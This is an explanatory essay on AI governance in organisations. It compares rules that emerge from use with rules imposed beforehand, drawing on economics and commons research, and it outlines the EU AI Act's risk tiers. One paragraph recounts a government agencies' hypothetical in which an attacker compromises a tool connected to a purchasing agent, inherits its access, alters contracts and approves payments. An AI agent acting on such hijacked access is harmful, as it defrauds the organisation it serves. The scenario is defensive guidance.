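# Governing AI tools: rules that grow out of use and rules imposed beforehand

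## What separates the two kinds of governance

Many people now use AI tools for part of their work, such as drafting letters, summarising contracts or writing software. Most of these tools are *generative AI*, meaning systems that produce new text, images or computer code based on patterns in large collections of data. The best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in 2022. The governance of these tools consists of the rules and practices that determine how people may use them.

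"Governance" has a wide and a narrow sense. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, uses the wide sense, which covers laws, regulations, voluntary standards, industry norms, and the practices of companies, design teams and individuals. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, uses the narrow sense, which covers an organisation's explicit rules on permitted use, roles and accountability. For a single tool, governance means settling five questions: who may use it, for what, with which data, under what checks, and who answers for mistakes. A hospital would settle all five if it let its office staff use a chatbot for letters to suppliers, forbade them to enter patients' names, required a person to read each letter before it went out, and held the sender responsible for the contents.

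Responsibility tends to be the hardest of these to determine. Schneider, Abraham and Meske (2024), in *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, tie it to traceability, since an organisation can hold someone to account only if it can trace what a system did to a user, a developer or a firm. Even then, who is responsible may be unclear. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a synthesis of earlier reviews, lists as an open question who is liable when AI produces work that fails despite human review.

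### Who makes the rules, and when

Two employers can end up with the same rules for an AI tool in very different ways. At one, the legal department writes the rules before anyone has an account. The other adds them gradually over some months, as staff use the tool and a few things go wrong.

The legal department's route is *imposed governance*, in which an *overseer* sets rules before people use a tool, and the rules bind people who did not write them. An overseer can be a regulator, a board, or a legal, security or compliance department. Overseers may ban a tool. They may require *approval before use*, a review that a tool or a change must pass before anyone relies on it. They may also set up *risk tiers*, which sort uses by possible harm and apply stricter rules where the possible harm is greater. *Emergent governance* consists of rules, habits and checks that people develop while building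 or using a tool, in response to what happens.

This contrast mixes the question of who makes the rules with the question of when they make them. Separating the two questions gives four combinations, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| | Before use | During or after use |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers make the rules | An insurer's compliance department bars staff from entering medical records into a chatbot, and only then opens the accounts. | A central office lets staff use a chatbot freely. After two wrong invoices go out, it orders a second person to check every figure. |
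| Users make the rules | Five translators agree, before their first job with a new tool, that none of them will use it for legal texts. | Designers find that an image tool garbles lettering, and get into the habit of adding all text by hand. |

The insurer's rule is a plain case of imposed governance. The invoice rule and the designers' habit are both emergent, because they respond to something that happened. The translators and the designers practise *decentralised governance*, in which teams or users make the decisions rather than one central body. Emergent and decentralised governance often go together, so they are easy to confuse. But the invoice rule is not decentralised, because a central office wrote it, and the translators made their decentralised agreement without responding to anything that had happened.

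Schiff treats centralisation as a separate dimension that recurs at every scale, from whether the world needs an international AI agency to whether a company should place an ethicist on each team or keep a central team of auditors. Schiff also distinguishes it from the choice between adaptive and enduring rules. This distinction is useful because imposed rules can be flexible, as when an overseer writes a rule in advance and sets a date for revising it. Emergent rules can also be rigid, since people can keep a habit that grew out of one bad week even after they stop using the tool that caused the trouble.

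Whether a rule counts as emergent or imposed also depends on whose use one has in mind. A clerk who joins a company a year after wrong invoices led it to adopt a checking rule had no part in making that rule but must follow it from the first day. To that clerk, it might as well have been imposed. "Emergent" describes how a rule came about, and an emergent rule can be as strict as any other.

Management research has made a similar distinction for decades. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) treats deliberate and emergent strategies as two ends of a continuum, with real organisations' strategies somewhere along it. The organisations in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* fall along a similar continuum. A bank is at what the study calls the "encoded" end, with a policy that requires a human in the loop (a person who takes part in or checks the process) for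 every AI system. A company at the "emergent" end was rushing to formalise its policies after nearly everyone there had already adopted generative AI.

An organisation only partly chooses which kind of governance it has. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* found that governance differed most by sector. Regulated industries have rules imposed from outside. In the defence case, national export regulations determine which computing infrastructure is allowed. Firms that sell services to other businesses and have no external regulator must make their own rules. Interviews cannot show how common each arrangement is, but the pattern suggests that some governance grows out of use because nobody was in a position to impose rules beforehand.

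### How experience becomes a rule

Emergent governance requires some way for experience to become a rule that people follow, including people who did not have the experience. An employer does not have emergent governance just because it has no AI policy.

An analyst might discover that a chatbot has made up a source in a report. If the analyst just resolves to be more careful, only that analyst has learned from it, and a colleague can still make the same mistake. The team has a rule once the analyst raises the problem at a meeting, the team agrees that somebody will check every source before a report leaves the office, and people object when a colleague skips the check.

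*Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026), a case study, describes an organisation with little governance of AI, where employees still made their own rules for using it. They learned by trying out different tools, prompts and ways of working, but few teams had agreed when and how to use AI. Good practices rarely spread to other teams or departments. Informal opinion leaders often influenced adoption more than official guidance did.

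A written policy does not guarantee that employees will know the rules or follow them. *Between Policy and Practice* (2026) compares software teams at three companies. One had an approval process with an internal expert group, at another top management made decisions on compliance grounds, and the third largely lacked a formal framework. One participant said that without guidelines, people often fall back on personal judgement, experience or informal principles. Where rules did exist, some employees got around them by using private accounts for work. At the company with the expert group, policy required at least two training sessions a year on AI and the relevant law, but some interviewees did not know about them. The company where top management made the decisions had an informal agreement that developers would use ChatGPT in their "private time". This agreement is a small example of governance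 that grows out of use, and it shows that such governance can be a workaround.

The lightest form of emergent governance is a shared habit, such as always telling a colleague which paragraphs the chatbot drafted. A template goes a step further by storing instructions that worked, so the next person can start from them. In peer review, a second person looks at the output before anyone relies on it. In an incident review, people meet after something has gone wrong to work out the cause and decide what to change. The most formal version is a revised policy, in which the organisation rewrites its official rules based on what it has learned.

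*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) examines how open-source projects, whose code anyone may inspect and offer changes to, handle contributions made with AI. Some now address instructions directly to AI coding tools in a file, often named AGENTS.md. The file at JabRef, a program for managing bibliographic references, prohibits these tools from committing generated code without human review, writing entire proposals for changes, or automating their submission. Such a file can stop a poor contribution before it takes up a reviewer's time. However, it works only if the tools read and follow it, and the project must keep it consistent with its rules for human contributors.

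Rules that develop separately can also conflict. A marketing department and a legal department may reach sensible but incompatible views on customer data. Schneider and colleagues accept that rules from individual departments can suit the task at hand better, but say that somebody must align them across the firm.

### Why general-purpose AI tools sharpen the question

Organizations could set rules for older business software before anyone used it, because the IT department bought it, installed it and handed out the accounts. A chatbot needs only a web browser, so rules written at the point of purchase come too late if employees have already started using it. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* describes traditional IT governance as ill-equipped for a technology that individual employees can access so easily.

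The result is *shadow AI*, which CMS's *Shadow AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for businesses, defines as employees' use of AI tools for daily tasks without their employer's knowledge, approval or oversight. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre regards it as a form of shadow IT, the older name for any technology outside an organisation's approved systems. Surveys suggest the practice is widespread, and the centre expects it to persist because staff take up new services faster than employers can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The centre also warns that a consumer service may keep what staff enter, or use it to improve the product. Rules could grow out of the experience staff gain from shadow AI, but people who hide their use can hardly share what they have learned.

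One response is to buy an *enterprise version*, a paid edition with contractual data protection and administrator controls. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes how administrators can decide who may build assistants inside ChatGPT, how widely staff may share them, and whether staff may use assistants from outside the company. Administrators can also use conversation records for compliance. Buying this version gives overseers back some of the leverage they had when they installed the software.

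A bank that buys a fraud-detection system knows its purpose and can test it against that purpose. An organisation that adopts a chatbot does not know in advance what staff will use it for. Schneider and colleagues point out that the same chatbot may be acceptable for polishing a marketing text but unacceptable for a patent application, where a leak of confidential information would do more damage. Users can also change what the tool does by writing an instruction, such as telling it to translate every message into German. The three researchers describe the scope of governance as "endogenous to use", meaning that what has to be governed depends partly on what people do with the tool.

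Rai, in *Taming generative AI*, an opinion piece by a lawyer at Hitachi Energy, adds that staff who began by using a tool for drafting and summaries may later apply it to personnel matters or compliance screening, sometimes without anyone having decided that they should. Rai concludes that governance "must begin with use". This only partly supports emergent governance, because an overseer could write all of Rai's guardrails before any employee uses the tool. They name the data that must never enter public tools, require people to review output before they use it, and limit business use to approved tools. The argument is less about when to write rules than about what they should cover, which is uses rather than the inner workings of models.

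*Custom assistants* further limit what approving a tool covers. A custom assistant is a chatbot that an employee sets up for one task with written instructions and documents. OpenAI calls its version a GPT, and its *Creating and editing GPTs* lists the parts: instructions, knowledge, capabilities, and connections to other software. Building one takes no programming, so the person who uses the tool is also, in a modest way, its developer. An overseer who has approved ChatGPT has not reviewed the assistants that staff later build with it.

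The tools also change every few months. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew several models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March as the date the GPT-5.1 models were withdrawn, and 3 April as the end of GPT-4o inside business customers' custom GPTs. OpenAI then ended the creation of new custom GPTs in affected enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026 and scheduled their standard retirement for 11 December. Plugins, which bundle instructions, files and connected apps, are to replace them. A company that spent the spring deciding who may publish a GPT has to revisit the question by winter. Habits also become outdated, because a team that has learned where one model tends to go wrong may find that its successor goes wrong somewhere else.

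Governance matters more for *AI agents* because they can take actions, such as changing code or sending messages, as well as answer questions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, distinguishes agents from ordinary generative AI on this basis. A chatbot's text usually has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent combines a language model with software tools, outside data and memory, and works without continuous human intervention. The agencies warn that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

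In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments, while the logs look legitimate. A single approval before use would not catch this, but waiting to learn from the incident would be expensive. The agencies recommend narrow access from the start and only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

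Staff can now build agents the way they built custom assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* gives examples such as an agent that collects figures every Friday, charts them and sends the team a report, and another that researches sales leads and drafts emails to them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, users choose which tools and data an agent can reach and when it needs permission, while administrators determine which groups may create and share agents and which tools those groups may connect. A sales team can therefore require its agent to get approval before sending an email, but administrators decide whether the team may build an agent at all.

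## The arguments for and against each approach

Whether the sales team or the administrators should decide what an agent may do depends partly on which of them knows more about the work. Economists argued over a much larger version of this question long before offices had computers. Most of the arguments now made about AI rules come from older disputes over planned economies, fisheries, pollution and accident law, and some apply to AI tools better than others.

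### Knowledge that no centre holds

The classic argument for leaving decisions to people close to the work began as an objection to central planning. Hayek (1945) wrote in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that running an economy would be purely a problem of logic if a planner had all the relevant facts, but nobody has them all. He accepted that well-chosen experts may be the best holders of scientific knowledge, but argued that they lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people who know these things can use that knowledge only if they make the decision themselves or take an active part in it.

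Reporting such knowledge to headquarters does not solve the problem. Hayek pointed out that a central authority works largely from statistics, and that whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, though those details may be the ones that matter. A form for approving AI tools has the same weakness. A single box for "summarising documents" would cover both a clerk who condenses meeting notes and one who condenses medical reports. The form also has nowhere to record that a chatbot tends to drop the last column of one supplier's price list.

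Hayek thought the "man on the spot" needs more than local knowledge, though. He also needs to know how his decisions fit in with everyone else's, and in a market he learns this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price goes up and thousands of firms use less of it, mostly without knowing why. A company has no equivalent signal when its marketing team's use of customer data in AI tools causes trouble for the legal department. If it leaves AI decisions to its teams, it therefore needs another way to pass on what they learn, such as incident reports or shared templates. Without one, Hayek's argument is much weaker.

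A more recent reply is that the centre can now learn things it once could not. Acemoglu (2023) observes that Hayek's critique has underpinned objections to all kinds of regulation for decades, and suggests that AI may have changed the situation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, work this out in a model with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. One quantity in the model, λ, is how many times more a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs the assets of both cafés together. Another, α, is the share of that effort's value that a manager could realise alone. Central ownership is sure to produce more in total if

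λ > 1 + 3α.

For instance, if a manager acting alone could realise a fifth of the value, coordination would have to raise the yield by more than 60 per cent to guarantee that result.

This assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If the managers cannot pass on their knowledge, the model implies instead that they should own the assets, because otherwise they have less reason to find out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI moves firms from the second situation towards the first by turning know-how into data that a central office can store and process. Their example is Walmart, which analyses detailed sales data centrally and can spot surplus stock that once only a local shopkeeper would have noticed.

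An employer that keeps records of its staff's chatbot conversations can learn about their work in much the same way, but it has no records until people start using the chatbot. The reply therefore weakens the case for decentralised governance much more than the case for emergent governance. It suggests that a central office could write good rules after watching the tool in use, but not that it could write them beforehand.

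### Users who govern themselves

Hayek's argument is about who should decide. It leaves open whether people who share something can agree on rules and keep to them, a question the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied for much of her career. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined *common-pool resources*, such as fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation systems, which are hard to keep people away from and where whatever one person takes is no longer there for anyone else. She found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines that had managed such resources for generations under their own rules, although many policy analysts had assumed that users would ruin them unless an outside authority intervened.

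Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from these cases, three of which bear most directly on AI tools. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. The monitors are users or answer to the users. People who break the rules face *graduated sanctions*, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.

Users who help make the rules can fit them to local conditions. Alicante, in eastern Spain, has a large dam, so farmers know roughly how much water is coming and can buy it at auction. In nearby Valencia, which lacked that storage, farmers take turns and each uses as much as the crops need. Ostrom concluded that no single set of rules could have dealt with the problems of all the region's systems. Irrigation systems that outside experts designed without the farmers often failed to deliver even the technical efficiency the experts wanted.

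Monitoring by peers can take little effort. When farmers take turns using irrigation water, the farmer whose turn is next waits by the gate and notices at once if the current user runs over time. Something similar happens in an office when one person has to work with another's AI-drafted text. An editor who has to fix every invented quotation has good reason to notice when a colleague stops checking them, and doesn't need the compliance department's prompting to complain.

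In *From Firms to Computation*, a theoretical paper that applies Ostrom's principles to firms using AI, Harré (2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how graduated sanctions can work even when each player gains by cheating. Two players each serve one year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player goes free and the other serves three years. Cheating saves a player one year whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Harré adds a penalty for each act of cheating, equal to a fixed severity multiplied by the number of times that player has cheated before.

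Suppose the severity is half a year. The first offence carries no penalty, the second carries half a year, and the third carries a full year, which cancels the gain. From the fourth onwards, a player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. A team could apply the same pattern by giving a reminder the first time someone sends out an unchecked report and withdrawing access to the tool if it keeps happening. People can then admit a first mistake without much fear, which matters if the team wants to learn from it.

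Ostrom described her design principles as "quite speculative" and chose the successful cases because they had lasted. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) later analysed 91 studies and found good empirical support for the principles. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) notes that many self-governing communities do well over long periods, but others fail to prevent overuse. *Design Principles for Global Commons* concludes that the principles largely suit global resources and the risks of emerging technologies too, but need some modification.

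It is less certain how well rules that grow out of use suit a company's AI tools. Ostrom's farmers worked the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to inherit them, so they had good reason to protect their reputations and put effort into rules. Office staff change jobs, and their tools change even faster. One person's use of a chatbot also doesn't normally leave less for others, as taking water from an irrigation canal does. Reviewers' time is a closer parallel to the water, because an open-source project has only so many hours of volunteer attention, and every careless AI-written contribution takes some of them away from other contributors.

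Ostrom also left out situations in which users could do major harm to outsiders. This seriously limits how far her work can support self-government in AI, where the person harmed may be a customer or a job applicant who has never met the team.

### Permission by default

People who defend the early internet's freedom from prior approval often call it *permissionless innovation*. In a 2014 book with that title, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Policy that guards against every worst case also prevents many of the best outcomes, and nobody can count the useful things that people never built. A company follows the same principle if it lets staff try any tool on harmless data and steps in only when something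 goes wrong.

The usual objection to letting rules grow out of use is that problems harm people in the meantime, often people other than the innovator. Email is an example. Its basic protocol had no reliable way to verify who sent a message, and this became very hard to fix once millions of people depended on it. The flaw contributed to spam and to phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender.

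Another reason to doubt approval in advance is specific to generative AI. Schneider and colleagues claim that what needs governing arises partly from how people use the tools. If they are right, no review before use can be complete, however careful it is. This problem goes further than Hayek's point that a planner lacks facts other people have, because a reviewer of a new chatbot would need to know about uses that nobody has thought of yet.

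Even when an organisation knows a tool's purpose in advance, problems may lie in how people work with it. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank whose fraud-detection system made technically sound predictions. However, some alerts went to the wrong team or to several teams at once, and customer-service staff sometimes contacted clients about alerts that the fraud analysts had not yet confirmed. Testing the model more thoroughly before launch would not have revealed these problems. The bank fixed them by mapping what happened to an alert at each step and deciding who was responsible for it.

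Schneider and colleagues based their claim on a review of published work and left it to later research to study how the framework works in practice. The claim is also compatible with many rules imposed beforehand. Before anyone logs in, a company can know which of its records are confidential and whether the provider will train future models on what staff enter. If the provider will, Schneider and colleagues say the company needs a policy prohibiting employees from using the model. A rule about data still applies when somebody invents a new use, so their argument counts mainly against lists of approved purposes, which would not cover that use.

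### Harm that arrives before the lesson

The case for imposed governance starts from the fact that people who learn by experience have to make mistakes first, and some mistakes cannot be undone. Waiting for experience makes sense only where people can recover from their mistakes. Ostrom recognised that users of a shared resource learn by trial and error, that some dams wash out in the first heavy rain, and that the errors may include disasters. If a chatbot garbles a newsletter, the sender can issue a correction. But if an employee pastes an unpublished invention into a public chatbot, or an agent deletes the only copy of a client's files, the team may learn a useful rule and still be unable to undo the damage.

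Teams also learn little from experience when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose a recruitment team uses a chatbot to sort applications, and it marks down people with gaps in their employment. The team sees that it is saving time. The rejected applicants do not know why they failed, and they have no part in the team's discussions of its rules. Emergent governance might then run smoothly and still only speed up an unfair process, because the team sees no sign of the harm.

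Lanzolla and colleagues extend this concern to harm that spreads between organisations. A biased diagnostic model can affect several hospitals and insurers, and a pricing error in an automated purchasing system can spread through a whole network of suppliers. No single firm sees all the connections, so the European Central Bank runs exercises that simulate how a disruption at one institution could spread through the financial system. Rules that grow out of daily use seem unlikely to cover such a failure, since each user sees only a small part of it.

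However, having an overseer write the rules does not automatically give outsiders a say. A compliance department works for the company and may consider job applicants only to the extent that they might sue. A regulator has a wider duty but can come under the influence of the industry it supervises, a problem known as *regulatory capture*. Harm to outsiders is a stronger argument for public regulation than for a company's internal approval process.

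Competition adds another difficulty, because a team that checks its work carefully may lose business to one that does not. Harré models how sets of rules spread among organisations. A set's success is the performance it produces minus the cost of running it, including monitoring, enforcement, coordination and updates. Sets with above-average success spread, and the others decline. The model counts only the performance of the organisation's own people and AI systems, not the effects on customers or bystanders. A check that mainly protects outsiders will therefore tend to die out, even if its benefits to society clearly exceed its cost. A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of skipping the check.

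The same model also supports keeping the burden of imposed rules low. Rules that users enforce on each other need less central administration, but they take time to spread and the burden of enforcement falls on the users. The model's results follow from its assumptions and don't establish how often competition actually drives out useful checks.

The *precautionary principle* generalises the concern that harm may come before rules have developed. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, which a group of scientists and activists issued in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear*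 (2005) that the stronger version cannot guide decisions if people apply it consistently, because regulation also carries risks and its supporters would have to prove it safe. For example, a hospital may harm patients by delaying a useful diagnostic tool, just as it may by adopting a bad one.

The moderate forms of precaution and permissionless innovation are fairly similar. Thierer's version of permissionless innovation makes an exception for serious harm, and the Rio Declaration's version of precaution applies only to serious threats. They differ mainly over who must produce the evidence when nobody knows how serious the harm would be. It seems reasonable to expect it from the objector when the tool is a chatbot that tidies grammar, but from the people who want to switch it on when it is an agent that can pay invoices.

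### Collingridge's dilemma

That uncertainty tends to be greatest when a rule would be easiest to introduce. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission considered dust from untarred roads to be the car's most serious problem. Nobody could have shown then that cars would choke the cities, and by the time they did, people had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

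Supporters of imposed governance can cite the dilemma as a reason to act early, while change is still easy. A firm can bar customer data from a chatbot in an afternoon if nobody has started using it. A year later, the same rule might break dozens of assistants that staff rely on every day. Supporters of emergent governance can cite the dilemma too, because early rule-makers tend to regulate the problems they can already see, as the royal commission's focus on dust shows. An organisation that wrote its AI policy around the problems of 2023 might have devoted most of it to clumsy prose and little to agents.

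Each side relies on half of Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and choose options that let them find and correct mistakes easily, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would resolve the dilemma. For an AI tool, that might mean signing a short contract, keeping instructions in a form that another product can read, and making sure some staff can still do the job without the tool. An organisation can take these steps without predicting what will go wrong. They make it less risky to wait for experience, because the organisation will still be able to act on what it learns.

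### Rules beforehand or payment afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell offered a more systematic way to choose in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared regulation, which tells people what to do before any harm occurs, with liability, which gives them a reason to be careful by making them pay for harm afterwards. Liability resembles emergent governance in that it lets people decide on their own precautions and responds once something has happened, though it does not itself produce new rules. Inside a company, the equivalent of paying damages might be a poor appraisal, a charge to the department's budget or the loss of an account.

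The first of Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risks. If the people carrying out an activity understand it better than the regulator, liability has the advantage because it lets them use what they know. For a workplace AI tool, this knowledge is split. An accounts team knows best which invoice errors would matter, but the security department is much more likely to know whether the provider stores the invoices and who could steal them. This favours leaving content checks to the team and setting data rules centrally.

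Shavell also asked whether the person responsible could pay for the harm. The threat of liability deters people much less when the damage could exceed everything they own. An employee who leaks a customer database can lose a job but cannot compensate a million customers, and a small company might go bankrupt without compensating them either. Shavell's reasoning supports setting rules beforehand for risks of that size, but gives no reason to do so for a weak marketing slogan, which the team can replace the next day.

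The third factor is the chance that the people responsible will never have to answer for the harm. Victims may not realise what happened, the damage may take years to appear, or nobody may be able to trace it. AI tools make this quite likely. A rejected applicant rarely learns that a chatbot sorted the applications, and a made-up figure may pass through several reports before anyone questions it. This again favours rules beforehand, including one that requires staff to keep records of what the tool produced. Those records would make it easier to hold people responsible later, so the rule supports both methods.

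The last factor is administrative cost. A liability system costs money mainly when harm occurs, while a regulator must pay to inspect safe activities as well as dangerous ones. In an office where staff use a chatbot hundreds of times a day for small jobs, approving each use would cost far more than correcting the occasional mistake. Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, that the other two factors favour regulation, and that the best arrangement would usually combine liability and regulation.

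### When a review pays for itself

The cost of inspecting safe tools along with faulty ones is easy to put into a formula. Suppose a company is deciding whether to review its AI tools before staff may use them. Review pays if

rFh > N(wv + c).

The left side is the loss that review prevents. F is the number of faulty tools, r is the share that reviewers catch, and h is the loss each faulty tool would otherwise cause. The right side is what review costs. N is the number of tools, w is the number of weeks each one waits, v is the value the company loses for each week of waiting, and c is the cost of reviewing one tool.

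A hypothetical company has 100 tools, of which 5 are faulty. Reviewing a tool before use takes six weeks and costs $3,000, and the company loses $2,000 for each week it can't use the tool. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the faulty tools. Each review therefore costs $15,000, of which $12,000 is due to delay. Reviewing all 100 tools costs $1.5 million and catches four faulty ones, so it pays only if a faulty tool would cause a loss of more than $375,000.

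Now suppose that the company can pick out the 20 riskiest tools, and that reviewing those catches three of the faulty ones.

| Tools reviewed | Total cost | Faulty tools caught | Break-even loss per faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | $1,500,000 | 4 | $375,000 |
| The 20 riskiest | $300,000 | 3 | $100,000 |
| The other 80 | $1,200,000 | 1 | $1,200,000 |

Reviewing the riskiest 20 of the 100 tools catches most of the faulty ones that a full review would, at a fifth of the cost. Reviewing the other 80 costs another $1.2 million and catches one more faulty tool. If a typical faulty tool would cost the company $200,000, the company should review the 20 and let staff start using the rest. This is the economic case for risk tiers, which the EU's AI Act and the drug company Moderna both use in some form.

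The saving depends on choosing the right 20. If the company chose them at random, they would contain one faulty tool on average, and the break-even loss would go back up to $375,000. Someone therefore has to know which uses are risky before the review begins, and part of that knowledge probably comes from earlier use. Faster reviews would help almost as much as sorting by risk. If the company reviewed all 100 tools but spent one week on each instead of six, the break-even loss would fall to $125,000.

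The formula depends on the number of faulty tools, which a company that has never reviewed its tools does not know. With one faulty tool instead of five, the break-even loss for a full review would be $1.875 million, and with ten it would be $187,500. The formula also does not account for irreversibility, since it treats ten losses of $100,000 the same as one loss of $1 million. A firm might survive the ten small losses, learning a little from each, but close after the large one.

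The company also may not count harm to other people. Suppose each faulty tool does $150,000 of damage, but only $60,000 of it falls on the company. Counting everyone's losses, reviewing the 20 riskiest tools would be worthwhile, since $150,000 is above the break-even figure of $100,000. But if the company counted only its own losses, it would skip the review. Shavell's argument for an outside regulator applies in this situation.

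Staff behaviour can also change how much review is worth. If users spot a faulty tool in its first week and tell each other, the loss is smaller and review saves less. If they get tired of waiting and secretly use unapproved tools, reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults, but the company still pays for the reviews.

### Light rules with a date for revision

*Adaptive governance* is an attempt to avoid acting either too early or too late. Overseers set light rules at the start and commit to revising them as they learn more. The idea comes from environmental management, where Ostrom and other researchers developed it. Reuel and Undheim (2024) apply it to AI in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*. They complain that lawmakers often leave a law unchanged for five or ten years, while expert knowledge about AI can go out of date within months.

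Reuel and Undheim propose light rules, but they want binding minimum standards from the beginning, with rounds of revision written into the law. Government committees of permanent officials, regularly joined by outside experts, would lead the revisions, and a shorter procedure would turn their recommendations into new requirements. Reuel and Undheim suggest that governments start with a few pilot measures before trying to make everything adaptive.

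Companies can do something similar on a smaller scale. At one global bank that Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed, a committee recorded the risk tier of each approved use of AI, the controls for that tier and who could approve changes. The bank then built these requirements into its credit-approval system so that relationship managers could not skip a step. Exceptions needed signatures from both the business and risk sides. In another example, a bank tested each new lending model on 100 existing client files and had relationship managers compare its recommendations with their own judgement before the model went live. The bank continued to review samples after launch.

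These controls began as imposed governance. They become adaptive when the organisation uses what happens afterwards to change them. Lanzolla and colleagues recommend giving named people the job of using incidents and near misses to set new thresholds or standards. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews with people responsible for AI and its risks at seven organisations, most of them in finance. It shows how such a system can work, but not whether firms that use one have fewer failures.

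Reuel and Undheim acknowledge that frequent revision has drawbacks. Quick decisions may leave loopholes or rest on shallow analysis, so they propose outside reviews and scheduled periods for deeper study. Businesses may also hesitate to invest if they cannot tell what next year's rules will require. Published timetables would help, as would transition periods when businesses can follow either the old or the new rule. Regulatory capture is harder to deal with, because every round of revision gives an industry another chance to lobby. Schneider and colleagues cite a proposal that would limit upheaval inside a company by keeping rules about fundamental values stable and changing only the detailed ones often.

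A more basic objection is that provisional rules often turn out not to be provisional. Some become permanent. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Other rules start out light and nobody tightens them. A 1976 US law on toxic substances let about 60,000 chemicals stay on the market without requiring a safety review of each, and Congress did not overhaul it until 2016. Collingridge's dilemma helps explain why light rules stay light, since people build their work around what those rules allow and then have a reason to oppose stricter ones.

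The date set for revising the rules matters less than what happens if everybody ignores it. Suppose a company lets its staff use a new agent under light rules for six months. If the rules continue automatically after that, anyone who wants stricter ones has to call a meeting and win the argument. If the agent's access ends automatically, the people who depend on it have to come to the meeting and explain what went wrong during the six months and what they did about it.

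## The EU AI Act: a law written before the tools it governs

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions that many AI systems must meet before companies may sell or use them. It is probably the most complete example of AI rules imposed beforehand. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Governments elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU "opted for binding rules instead", as Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

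The Act is modelled on EU product safety law, which requires the maker of a toy or a lift to show that the product meets safety requirements before selling it. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The *deployer*, an organisation that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

### Classes fixed by purpose

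The Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers. It bans a short list of practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. *High-risk* systems may go on sale only if they meet a long list of requirements. Some high-risk systems are safety parts of products covered by the laws in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. Chatbot providers have a lighter duty to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes hardly any duties on providers of most other AI systems, such as spam filters.

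A system's tier depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Similar tools can therefore fall into different tiers. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes software that ranks applicants as high-risk, but not software that only schedules their interviews. A tool that helps applicants tailor their own CVs isn't high-risk either, because the employer has no control over it.

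These examples answer part of Hayek's objection to central planning. Regulators who sort tools by use do not have to treat all hiring software alike, though they still need to know the use in advance.

### From the maker to the employer

Suppose a company wants to sell software that compares each CV with a job description and lists the five best matches for the recruiter. The Commission's examples put this kind of tool in the high-risk tier because it could rank candidates low, or exclude them, because of their gender or a disability. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that even if a recruiter makes the final choice, a system may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance.

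The rules that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2024 then take the company through these steps:

1. It identifies the risks to applicants, reduces them and tests the result. One risk is that the software marks down people who took time off to raise children.
2. It checks that its training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and looks for bias in them.
3. It writes technical documentation and designs the software so that it keeps logs and a person can override or stop it.
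4. It writes instructions that tell employers what the tool is for, how accurate it is and what its known limits are.
5. It sets up a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as testing and reporting incidents.
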